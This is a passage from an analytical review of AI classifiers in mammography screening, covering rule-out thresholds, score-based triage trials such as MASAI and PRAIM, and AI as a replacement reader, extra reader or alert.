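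### One threshold at different sites

Pedemonte and colleagues tested a more accurate classifier, with the threshold set so that 99% of cancers in earlier data scored above it. They simulated rule-out on data from Washington University in St. Louis, ONsite (a chain of American clinics) and the British OPTIMAM dataset. Most of the team worked for or held shares in Whiterabbit.ai, the company developing the software.

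| Data | Ruled out, all scanners | Older scanner | Newer scanner | Reduction in false recalls, all scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington University | 41.6% | 54.0% | 34.9% | 31.1% |
| ONsite | 19.5% | 36.5% | 10.0% | 11.9% |
| OPTIMAM | 36.8% | 37.2% | 13.8% | 17.1% |

False recalls fell because the software ruled out cancer in some healthy women whom radiologists had recalled. They fell by a smaller percentage than the workload did, because mammograms that look suspicious to radiologists tend to score higher. At Washington University, biopsies that found no cancer fell by only 7.4%.

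On the newer scanner at ONsite, the software ruled out 10.0% of examinations and prevented 4.1% of false recalls. Pedemonte and colleagues attribute the gap between scanners to their development data, which contained 4,867 cancers from the older model and 1,294 from the newer one. That imbalance cannot explain why the software ruled out 34.9% of examinations on the newer scanner at Washington University. The classifier uses earlier mammograms when they are available, but only 4% of ONsite's examinations had them, which may have contributed to the lower rate there.

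Across the three datasets, rule-out missed two cancers that radiologists had found, both in the British data. It missed none at Washington University, but that test set had only 101 cancers, and the 95% confidence interval included a loss of up to 3.8% of those the radiologists found. Pedemonte and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as before.

### What the large workload cuts count

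Some studies that report large workload savings from low scores still have a radiologist read every examination. Hickman, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Mammography Breast Cancer Screening Triage Using Deep Learning*, tested three commercial algorithms on 78,849 examinations from two British screening sites. With thresholds set for 99% sensitivity, the algorithms placed 35.0%, 53.2% and 55.6% of examinations in the low group. With one radiologist still reading that group, at most one of 887 screen-detected cancers went undetected. At exactly 99% sensitivity, about nine of those cancers would fall below the threshold and be missed if no radiologist read the group.

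Hickman and colleagues also simulated sending about 1% more women for further assessment because their scores were high. This flagged 5% to 8% of interval cancers and 5% to 6% of cancers found at the next screen. Combining the two steps raised sensitivity by 2.7 percentage points over double reading and lowered specificity by 0.9 points.

A widely reported 77% cut in second readings comes from a French study by Tourasse and colleagues, *AI as a Safety-Net Reader* (2026). In France, a second radiologist reads only the mammograms that the first has judged negative. The study covered 55,589 of these, from six radiology centres between 2015 and 2019, according to a trial registry entry on MedPath. The software rated 76.6% of them low risk, and these would skip the second reading. The first radiologist would still read every mammogram, so total readings would fall by about 38%.

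Murphy, in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, attributes 183 additional recalls and 12 cancers to the software. But one of the 12 cancers was in the low-risk group, which suggests that the recalls came from the human second readers. If so, the second readers found one cancer in about every 4,600 mammograms, and having no radiologist read the low-risk group would have missed one of those 12 cancers.

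True rule-out can also remove a large share of the reading. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study by Moshina and colleagues of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations. Sending only the high-risk ones to a radiologist would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of screen-detected cancers.

A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested the idea prospectively in 31,301 women. Software classified low-risk examinations as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with software support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that reading workload fell by 63.6% compared with standard double reading. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women and recall from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more recalls for each extra cancer. Leaving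 examinations unread cannot find more cancers, so the gain must have come from how radiologists read the remaining third.

### Automating the "normal" tag in Germany

The German PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues provides the largest count of cancers below a rule-out threshold. Its software tagged 262,055 of 461,818 examinations (56.7%) as normal, but radiologists read them anyway. They recalled 3,067 of these women and found cancer in 45. That is 1 in 5,800 of the women tagged normal, and 1.6% of all the cancers the programme detected.

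Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if radiologists had read none of the tagged examinations. They compared this scenario with the results for women whose radiologists worked without the software, adjusting for differences between the groups.

| Compared with reading without software | Radiologists read everything | Tagged examinations unread |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer detection rate | 17.6% higher | 16.7% higher |
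| Recall rate | 2.5% lower | 15.0% lower |
| Consensus conferences | 1.4% higher | 19.4% lower |

PRAIM's software also warned radiologists when they had judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal, and those warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Rule-out slightly reduced the gain in detection rather than causing it, and most of the recalls it prevented were false alarms.

The 45 cancers do not include interval cancers. Eisemann and colleagues required at least 200 days of follow-up, which is long enough to record a diagnosis after a recall but much shorter than the two years between German screens. A woman whose cancer both the software and the radiologists missed is therefore counted as healthy for now.

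Counting interval cancers could raise the cancer rate among women tagged normal in PRAIM from 0.17 to about 1.3 per 1,000. If Germany has 2 interval cancers per 1,000 women, as in the cohort, PRAIM's women would have about 920. When Mirai removed a similar share of examinations, it dismissed about a third of the cancers that radiologists had missed. The same proportion in PRAIM would add about 300 cancers to the 45 already counted. Rule-out would not have caused these extra misses, since radiologists had read the images and passed them. But they matter when telling a dismissed woman how likely she is to have cancer.

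The count of 45 may also understate the cancers lost. Radiologists found 0.23 cancers per 1,000 tagged examinations when neither used the software's viewer, and 0.13 when at least one did. The tag may have made them less careful, but the difference could also be due to chance or to radiologists choosing which examinations to read with the software. At the higher rate, they would have found 61 cancers in the whole tagged group.

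### Whether the trade is worth making

PRAIM's figures strongly support rule-out. Radiologists read tagged examinations about 524,000 times and found 45 cancers, or one per 11,600 readings, compared with one per 333 in the cohort. They recalled 68 women for each cancer found in this group, compared with about 7 in the whole programme. With rule-out, women with tagged examinations could have had their results at once, and about 3,000 healthy women would have avoided a recall.

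The percentage of reading time saved is smaller than the percentage of examinations removed, because easy mammograms take less time to read. In PRAIM, radiologists using the software averaged 39 seconds on a tagged examination and 67 on any other. Leaving the tagged ones unread would have removed 59% of the examinations they read but only about 46% of their reading time. Screen reading is also only part of a radiologist's job, and *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, found that halving it would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload.

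Some radiologists object to missing any cancer that a person would have seen. The review *The Impact of Dense Breasts on the Stage of Breast Cancer* cites a tomosynthesis system that could have cut the workload by almost 40% but missed 4 of 459 cancers that radiologists had detected. In an editorial on that study, Philpotts suggested that women would not accept such misses. Supporters can reply that human readers miss far more cancers, but the 4 women would have been diagnosed earlier under the existing system, and rule-out mostly benefits other people.

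Leaving examinations unread also removes a safeguard. If a scanner update lowers the scores of women with cancer, radiologists who still read those images may notice, whereas a rule-out programme might learn of the fault only when interval cancers rise. In Pedemonte and colleagues' study, the unfamiliar scanner made the software dismiss fewer women, which is safer, but another change could make it dismiss more. The law may also require a person to read each mammogram.

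Keeping one reader on the low-scoring group answers most of these objections and requires a moderate amount of reading. In GEMINI, a British study described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a simulated version of this workflow cut reading by 37% and missed none of the cancers that routine screening had found. In PRAIM, a single reader for the tagged examinations would have made 262,055 readings to find at most the 45 cancers, or one per 5,800 readings. France may already do nearly as many second readings for each cancer they find, about 4,600 if the second readers found the 12 cancers. A programme that considers those second readings worthwhile would have little reason to leave the low-scoring group unread, unless it has too few radiologists to read it.

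## Using the score to decide how many radiologists read

The first completed randomised trial of a classifier in breast screening tested its use in deciding whether one or two radiologists read each examination. Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) took place in southwest Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every examination. For half of the women, software scored the examination first, and most of those examinations then went to a single radiologist. The team published a safety check in 2023, the full count of detected cancers in 2025 and the interval cancer results in 2026.

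### Who read what, and who decided

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow in which Transpara version 1.7.0 scored examinations from 1 to 10. The software's makers calibrate the scale so that about a tenth of examinations receive each score. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The second radiologist could see the first one's verdict, as is usual in the study's region. If the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination.

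Radiologists saw the score in their worklist and next to the images. On examinations scoring 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious spots and scored each one from 1 to 98. Radiologists had to read the images without the marks first, then switch the marks on. The team left marks off lower-scoring examinations because the marks might have distracted readers or led to false recalls.

The worklist flagged the top 1% of examinations as "extra high risk", and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. No score triggered an automatic recall. A radiologist could recall the woman, clear her or refer her to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together. Radiologists recalled only 39% of the 655 women flagged as extra high risk over the whole trial.

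The safety check gives the results by score for the first 39,996 women in the software group.

| Score | Women | Readers | Marks | Recalls | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | No | 259 | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 181 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 416 | 208 |
| No score | 306 | Two | No | 5 | 0 |

The 7% of examinations that kept a second reader contained 85% of the cancers found. Among examinations scored 1 to 7, radiologists read about 5,000 for each cancer, close to the 5,800 calculated for a single reader of PRAIM's "normal" group.

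### How the trial assigned women and radiologists

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites. Most were aged 40 to 74 and came every 18 months to two years. Their invitations described the trial, and 172 opted out. The hospital's image archive assigned the rest at random after the mammogram, so neither the women nor the radiographers knew which group each woman was in.

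The radiologists had to know which group they were reading for, because they saw the scores. To stop them from choosing, each one rolled a die before every session and read for the control group on a 1, 2 or 3 and for the software group on a 4, 5 or 6. Sixteen radiologists took part, all at one hospital unit in Malmö. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone, and fifteen of the sixteen qualified.

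The trial team checked safety after 80,000 women because single reading might have missed cancers. They could have stopped the trial if the detection rate had fallen to 3 per 1,000, from the usual local rate of 5. The detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the software group and 5.1 in the control group.

### Fewer readings and more cancers

The detection and workload figures below are from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The last three rows are from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

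| | With software | Double reading | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |
| Screen-detected cancers | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Recalls | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| False positives | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% | 1.19 (1.04–1.37) |
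| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | p = 0.031 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | p = 0.88 |

The software group had 83 more recalls than the control group, and 76 of those were women with cancer. That is an unusually high proportion. The Spanish study from the previous section had about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer found.

The 44% is the reduction in the number of readings, including those at consensus meetings; nobody measured reading time. Lång and colleagues estimated that, at 50 examinations an hour, the readings saved over the first 80,000 women would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months. The share of time saved was probably below 44%, because most of the readings saved were of low-scoring examinations, which are quick to read.

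Extra recalls offset some of the saving in readings. Ilse Vejborg, who heads the screening programme in Denmark's Capital Region, estimates that one assessment appointment is equivalent to 30 to 50 single readings. At that rate, the 83 extra recalls would equal about 2,500 to 4,200 readings, less than a tenth of the 48,444 saved.

Since fewer readings cannot explain the extra cancers, the gain must have come from the marks, the visible scores, the instruction to recall the top 1%, or some combination of these. MASAI tested them together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed. A programme that adopted the sorting but hid the marks should therefore not count on finding 29% more cancers. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the readers because they theorised that people look harder when they know cancer is likely.

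The gain also grew during the trial, from 20% at the safety check to 29% at the end. Subtracting the first count from the final one leaves 94 cancers among the last 13,000 or so women in the software group and 59 among a similar number of controls. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with the software and coming to trust it. Chance is also a plausible explanation with numbers this small, and the first count was preliminary and may have missed some late diagnoses.

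### What the interval cancers establish

The trial's primary outcome, which determined its size, was the interval cancer rate. There were 82 interval cancers in the software group and 93 in the control group, a 12% lower rate with the software. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that the software "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* also reported a 12% reduction, although its headline wrongly indicates an increase.

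MASAI tested for non-inferiority, and the team decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers because of how much reading the new workflow would save. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. Its upper end is below 1.20, so the software met the non-inferiority criterion. But the interval also includes no difference and increases of up to 18%, so the trial did not establish a reduction in interval cancers.

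The p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two workflows led to identical interval cancer rates, a gap at least as large as 82 against 93 would occur in about four trials out of ten. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also describes the 12% difference as non-significant.

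The result is still useful because it makes a large rise in missed cancers unlikely, and such a rise is the main concern in dropping the second reader for nine examinations in ten. The 12% fall in interval cancers in MASAI may well be real, but these cancers are so rare that proving it would take a far bigger trial. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 at the usual significance level. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the English trial launched in November is due to include nearly 700,000 women in total.

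Gommers and colleagues also found fewer interval cancers of the more worrying kinds in the software group. It had 75 invasive cancers, against 89 in the other group, and 38 tumours that were larger than 20 mm or otherwise more advanced, against 48. But these are subsets of the same 82 interval cancers in the software group and 93 in the other, and Gommers and colleagues present the differences as descriptive.

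### Where the extra cancers came from

The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is statistically significant, and it may look like a second and stronger proof that the software prevents missed cancers. It is mostly the rise in detection again, in another form. MASAI used the usual programme definition, which counts screen-detected and interval cancers:

338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

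If the software group had had 93 interval cancers, exactly as many as the controls, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

The total number of cancers also differed, with 420 in the software group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer. Screening with software found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer surfaced before the next screen. Chance may explain part of the remaining difference of 65. The rest are cancers that would have gone undetected for the full two years under standard double reading.

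Some of the extra cancers found with the software would have been detected at the women's next screen, so the software brought those diagnoses forward by up to two years. Others might never have caused any problems, and detecting these is called overdiagnosis. Both kinds raise the detection rate and the sensitivity, but only finding the first kind can help the women.

The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the increase was almost entirely in tumours of 20 mm or less. Low-grade DCIS, the type most likely to be harmless, did not increase, with three cases in each group. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the slowest-growing grade, which rose from 67 to 100.

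The next screening round should help to show whether the software mainly found cancers earlier. If it did, women in the software group should have fewer cancers in that round, and fewer advanced ones. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that the team plans to study this, along with costs.

### How far the Swedish result travels

MASAI tested one version of one product, on images from one manufacturer's machines, with sixteen radiologists from a single unit, fourteen of whom had more than five years' experience. The radiologists recalled about 2% of women, half the rates in Germany and England, and dismissed most of the software's strongest warnings. Less experienced or more cautious readers might have recalled many more of the flagged women, which would have raised the false-positive rate.

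The team did not record race or ethnicity, because Swedish clinics do not routinely collect this information, although up to 35% of the invited population had an immigrant background. The trial also has no data on deaths from breast cancer. Interval cancers are a reasonable early sign, since they tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, but detecting a difference in mortality would require many more years and women.

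### Routine use in Copenhagen

Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, began sorting examinations with Transpara in November 2021, while MASAI was still recruiting. One senior radiologist read the low-scoring examinations, two read the rest with the software's help, and radiologists made every recall decision. The region at first counted scores up to 5 as low, then raised the limit to 7 in May 2022.

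*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared women screened in the year before the change with those screened in the year after it.

| | Before | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Recall rate | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| False positives | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 22.6% | 33.6% |
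| Median time since last screen | 845 days | 993 days |

Screen readings fell by 33.5%. The reduction was smaller than in Sweden's MASAI trial because about two thirds of examinations went to a single reader, compared with 92% in MASAI.

Recalls fell while detection rose, which looks better than MASAI's result, but the women were not randomised. Those screened with the software had waited about five months longer since their previous mammogram, which gave tumours more time to grow and become visible. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026) compares women with similar gaps between mammograms. Among those who had waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years, detection rose from 6.4 to 9.6 per 1,000, so the longer wait is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

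The fall in recall from 3.09% to 2.46% after the software arrived is less impressive because the starting rate was unusually high. According to Vejborg's figures, the region had recalled only 2.5% of women in its 2018–2020 screening round. A larger share of the extra cancers were also non-invasive than in Sweden. In Lauritzen and colleagues' comparison, 34 of the 57 additional cancers had not spread into the surrounding tissue, against 23 of 76 in MASAI.

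Vejborg also reports that, up to the end of 2022, single readers assessed 53,438 low-scoring examinations, recalled 215 women and diagnosed 14 cancers, or about one for every 3,800 examinations. In all 14 cases the lesion was new or had changed since the woman's last mammogram. The radiologists had the earlier images for comparison and the software did not, which is a reason to keep one reader.

The first Danish comparison followed women for only about six months, too short to count interval cancers. A later before-and-after study by Lauritzen, with 270,974 women, counted them. Sensitivity rose from 69.7% before the software to 73.3% with it (p = 0.049), and the interval cancer ratio fell from 30.3% to 26.7%.

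Those two results are the same finding, because each pair of figures adds up to 100%. The ratio is the share of all cancers that are diagnosed between screens, so it falls whenever screening finds more cancers, even if just as many women have an interval cancer. The study's detection rate rose from 6.5 to 7.8 per 1,000. If all the percentages refer to the same women, the interval cancer rate was about 2.8 per 1,000 before and after. Like the Swedish evidence, these results support the view that sorting does not increase interval cancers, but they leave open whether the extra detection prevents any.

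### A Spanish trial that removed both readers

Ciurescu and colleagues found three randomised or paired prospective trials in the literature up to 2025, and only MASAI tested sorting. Results from a second sorting trial, AITIC in Córdoba, Spain, were published in 2026. As described in the previous section, radiologists in AITIC did not read low-scoring examinations. The trial used Transpara, as did MASAI and the Danish programme.

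Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, used a paired design, in which every woman's examination went through both standard double reading and the software workflow. Both workflows were therefore tested on the same cancers, so a difference between them is less likely to be due to chance. However, the trial cannot compare interval cancers, because a woman received treatment if either workflow found her cancer, and nobody can observe what would have happened under the other workflow alone.

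The rise in detection had a 95% confidence interval of 6.6% to 24.4%, and the rise in recall had one of 9.0% to 20.6%. Recall failed its non-inferiority test. According to the abstract reproduced by the Institut national du cancer (2026), both increases came from ordinary mammograms. Among the 17,333 women who had them, the software workflow found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 and recalled about 13 more women per 1,000. Among the 13,968 women who had tomosynthesis, detection and recall both stayed about the same, while the workload fell by 65.5%.

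One possible reason is that radiologists already see more on tomosynthesis, which leaves the software less to add. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a programme using tomosynthesis can expect sorting to save work but not to find more cancers. The 29% increase in cancer detection in MASAI applies only to ordinary mammograms.

Neither trial shows whether the low-scoring group needs one reader or none. MASAI always kept one. AITIC removed both, but it also changed how the remaining examinations were read, so its overall detection rate cannot show whether cancers were missed in the unread group. Single readers found 6 cancers in 30,464 Swedish examinations and 14 in 53,438 Danish ones, and these counts are more direct evidence for choosing between one reader and none.

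### Reading order and extra scans

Radiologists can also use the score to choose which examinations to read first. In the United States, women often go home before anyone has looked at their mammogram, and a recalled woman has to make a second trip. Reading every examination before the woman leaves would take too many radiologists, but they could read a few suspicious ones while the women wait, then do any extra imaging the same day.

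*Artificial Intelligence Could Help Prioritize Mammograms for Faster Follow-Up* (Miglioretti, 2026) describes a test of this idea in which researchers used the scores of two commercial algorithms to rank 3,468 old tomosynthesis examinations from the University of California, Davis.

| Read immediately | Examinations | Share of screen-detected cancers | Share of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2% of scores | about 70 | 50% | 7.5–9.0% |
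| Top 10% of scores | about 350 | 75–90% | 25.8–28.8% |

The examinations came from eleven weeks of screening, so the top 2% amounts to one or two per working day. Half of the women with screen-detected cancer could have had their extra images immediately, with very little disruption. Most recalled women would still have had to come back, because the algorithms are designed to detect cancer and radiologists also recall women for harmless findings. The data contained only 20 screen-detected cancers, so the percentages are rough. The risk is low, however, because a radiologist eventually reads every examination and the only harm from a wrong score is lost time.

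The other use of the score comes after the radiologists have read the mammogram. A woman whose mammogram looks normal may still have a high score for future risk, and a programme could offer her magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which finds many cancers that mammograms miss but costs too much to offer everyone. ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial in Sweden, tested this in 1,315 women with negative mammograms whom the AISmartDensity software had rated as high risk. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reported the main results in December.

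The trial counted "early detection failures", meaning interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes. Over 27 months there were 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it, or one failure avoided for about every 47 women assigned to MRI. If the groups were equal in size, about 17 women had a failure without MRI and 3 with it. These small numbers leave the size of the benefit uncertain, though its direction is clear.

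Interval cancers alone fell by 19.4 per 1,000, about eleven times the interval cancer rate in MASAI's control group. The software had evidently picked out women at very high risk. In an earlier trial, DENSE, offering MRI to women with extremely dense breasts reduced interval cancers by 4.1 per 1,000. The ScreenTrustMRI team interprets the difference as evidence that selecting women by score works better than selecting them by density. That is plausible, but the two trials studied different women, and neither directly compared the two methods.

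## AI as second reader or safety net

In the previous section's workflows, the software's score determined how many people read an examination. A programme can instead use the software in the same way on every examination, either to replace the second reader, to act as an extra reader after two people, or to alert a radiologist who has just called a suspicious image normal. Only replacing the second reader reduces the number of human readings. The other two uses are meant to catch missed cancers.

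### One examination, three workflows

The first reader of a mammogram may overlook a faint cluster of calcifications that turns out to be cancer, but the software may give it a high score.

If software replaces the second reader and flags an examination that the human reader called normal, the programme treats this like any other disagreement and sends the examination to arbitration. If the software also gives a low score, the woman returns to routine screening after a single human reading, even if a second person would have seen calcifications that the first missed.

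If the software is an extra reader, a second person reads the examination first. If that person also overlooks the calcifications, ordinary double reading would give a normal result, but the software's high score sends the images to a further reader, who can start the recall process.

With an alert, the first reader enters "normal" and then sees a warning with the calcifications marked. The same radiologist can keep the verdict or change it, and a change sends the examination to a consensus conference. If the radiologist keeps the verdict, the other reader may still catch the cancer.

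| Workflow | Human readings for 10,000 women, before arbitration | Who checks the software's flag | Could it lose a cancer that two people would find? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 10,000 | Arbitrators | Yes, if only the second reader would have seen it |
| Extra reader | 20,000, plus one per flagged examination | A further reader | Only if people read less carefully |
| Alert | 20,000, plus a second look after each alert | The radiologist who called it normal | Only if people read less carefully |

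### Replacing the second reader in Stockholm

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower et al., 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that mainly tested whether software could replace radiologists. Software alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists. Two radiologists and a commercial program read the mammograms of 55,581 women at one Stockholm hospital. If any of the three flagged an examination, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The team could then calculate how many cancers each combination of readers would have found in the same women.

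| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and the software | 261 |
| Two radiologists and the software | 269 |

Adding the software to two radiologists increased the number of cancers detected by 19, and then removing the second radiologist reduced it by 8. One radiologist with the software therefore detected 11 more cancers than two radiologists, an increase of 4% (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). Recalls were 4% lower than with two radiologists, according to figures cited by Eisemann and colleagues.

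This paired design, like AITIC's, cannot show whether replacement would change the number of interval cancers. The radiologists also knew that a colleague would read the same images. A radiologist who is the only human reader might be more careful or rely more on the software.

### How much time replacement saves

Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one human reader with Google's software in their data from five NHS services. They estimated that this would remove nearly half of the initial readings but create more disagreements for people to settle.

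| | Two people | One person and the software | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial human readings | 249,916 | 133,943 | 46.4% fewer |
| Arbitration readings | 7,740 | 12,408 | 60.3% more |
| Total reader time, in equivalent initial readings | 288,616 | 195,983 | 32.1% less |

Initial readings fell by just under half because people still read an examination twice if the software could not process it. The counts imply about 9,000 such examinations, or 7% of the total.

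The totals also imply that the team assumed each arbitration reading took as long as five initial readings. On that basis, the extra arbitration cancelled a fifth of the time saved on initial readings. If each arbitration reading took as long as ten, the overall saving would fall from 32% to 21%. The extra arbitration may also fall to different staff from those whose time is saved, because some NHS services use radiographers for initial readings but not for arbitration.

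The simulated workflow detected 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women. Double reading detected 8.7 when every proposed recall went to arbitration and 8.5 when only disagreements did, so replacement raised detection by 17.7% and 20.2%, respectively. The workflow detected 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but it missed 40 that they had found. Kelly and colleagues classed 215 of the 231 and 35 of the 40 as high-risk.

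That gain is far larger than the 4% in Stockholm, where people discussed the cases the software flagged. Nobody had done so in the British data, so any simulation has to assume what arbitrators would have decided. If they had recalled only the women whose tumour the software marked exactly (a little over half, as noted earlier), replacement would have gained about 127 cancers and lost 40, a net gain of about 0.8 per 1,000 women instead of 1.6.

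### An extra reader in Hungary and Scotland

In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer*, Ng and colleagues (2023) tested the use of software called Mia to prompt an extra reading in Hungary. Several of them worked for Kheiron, which made the software. After two radiologists had decided against recall, a further radiologist looked at the examinations that Mia had flagged. They began with a pilot at one site, ran a larger pilot and then put the software into routine use.

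Across the three phases, the further reading found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and added 1.6 to 3.0 recalls per 1,000. About 83% of the extra cancers were invasive. Between 7% and 11% of examinations needed this reading, which increased the total reading workload by 4% to 6%.

Those figures amount to roughly 45 to 160 extra readings for each extra cancer, compared with 333 readings per cancer in the invented cohort. Extra readings that the software selects are therefore a good use of radiologists' time, but they do not relieve a shortage of radiologists.

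Scotland's GEMINI study also used Mia as an extra reader in live screening. Among 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area, the software led to the diagnosis of 11 cancers that routine double reading had missed, or 1.0 per 1,000 women. The 37% cut in reading described earlier came from a simulation of a different workflow, so a programme could not assume it would get both benefits.

Two readers had already cleared these examinations, so neither study needed a control group to show that the extra cancers would otherwise have been missed at that screen. But without a control group, the studies cannot show whether people read less carefully when they know that software will check for misses. They also cannot show how many of the cancers would have caused harm before the next screen.

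### A single reader in South Korea

Where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, the software has no second reader to replace and can only add a check. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*, by Chang and colleagues (2025), reports a preliminary analysis of this use in 24,543 women in South Korea. Breast radiologists recorded a decision without the software, then looked at its output and could change their decision.

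In AI-STREAM, radiologists found 123 cancers before seeing the AI output and 140 afterwards, an increase of 13.8%, or 0.7 per 1,000 women. The recall rate did not change significantly. The same radiologists assessed the same women both times, which removes most other differences between the two sets of results. But a radiologist who expects a second look may be less careful in the first, and a second look might find some cancers even without AI. The gain over ordinary single reading may therefore be smaller than the gain AI-STREAM measured.

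### Alerts in German screening

PRAIM, the largest study of alerts, included 461,818 women and 119 radiologists and ran from July 2021 to February 2023. Vara's software scored every examination, but radiologists saw the results only if they used Vara's viewer instead of their usual one. The viewer displayed the "normal" tags and showed an alert whenever a radiologist cleared one of the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations.

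Eisemann and colleagues put an examination in the software group if at least one of its two readers had used the viewer. That group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079. In 59% of the software group, only one of the two readers had used the viewer, so the study probably understates the effect of alerting both readers.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, a rise of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval 6.5% fewer recalls to 1.7% more). The positive predictive value of recall rose from 14.9% to 17.9%. More than half of the extra cancers were DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000.

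The unadjusted figures look much less favourable. Detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without it, while recall was 44.5 per 1,000 with it and 38.4 without. PRAIM's finding that the software did not increase recalls therefore depends on the adjustment.

### Why PRAIM needed adjusting

Radiologists chose a viewer for each examination and could see the "normal" tags in their worklist before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations quickly in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because Vara's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because marks made in one company's viewer did not display properly in another's at the consensus conference.

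As a result, the software had tagged 59.4% of examinations in the software group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The software group therefore contained more easy examinations and, other things being equal, fewer cancers. The team learned of the habit from feedback sessions during data collection and had to replace its original analysis plan.

The new analysis estimates, for each examination, the probability e that its readers would use Vara's viewer. The estimate depends on which radiologists read the examination and whether it had a "normal" tag. The analysis then weights each examination by the probability of the choice the readers did not make:

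weight in the software group = 1 − e

weight in the control group = e

Suppose a pair of radiologists used the viewer for 90 of 100 tagged examinations. Each of those 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 gets a weight of 0.9, so each group has a total weight of 9. Radiologists who almost always or almost never used the viewer have little influence on the result, because they have few examinations in one of the two groups.

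The two parts of the adjustment can be separated using the paper's counts. The middle row below adjusts both groups to the same share of "normal" tags (56.7%, as in the whole study) but does not adjust for who read the examinations.

| Per 1,000 women | Detection with software | Detection without | Recall with software | Recall without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | 44.5 | 38.4 |
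| Same share of "normal" tags | 6.9 | 5.6 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Full weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Correcting for the tags alone produces the gain in detection, but it also widens the recall gap from 6 to 10 per 1,000. The gap disappears only when the analysis also accounts for the radiologists. The most likely explanation is that radiologists who used Vara's viewer most would have recalled more women anyway. If so, the adjusted result is a fair estimate for radiologists who switched between viewers, but weak evidence about those who used Vara's almost all the time.

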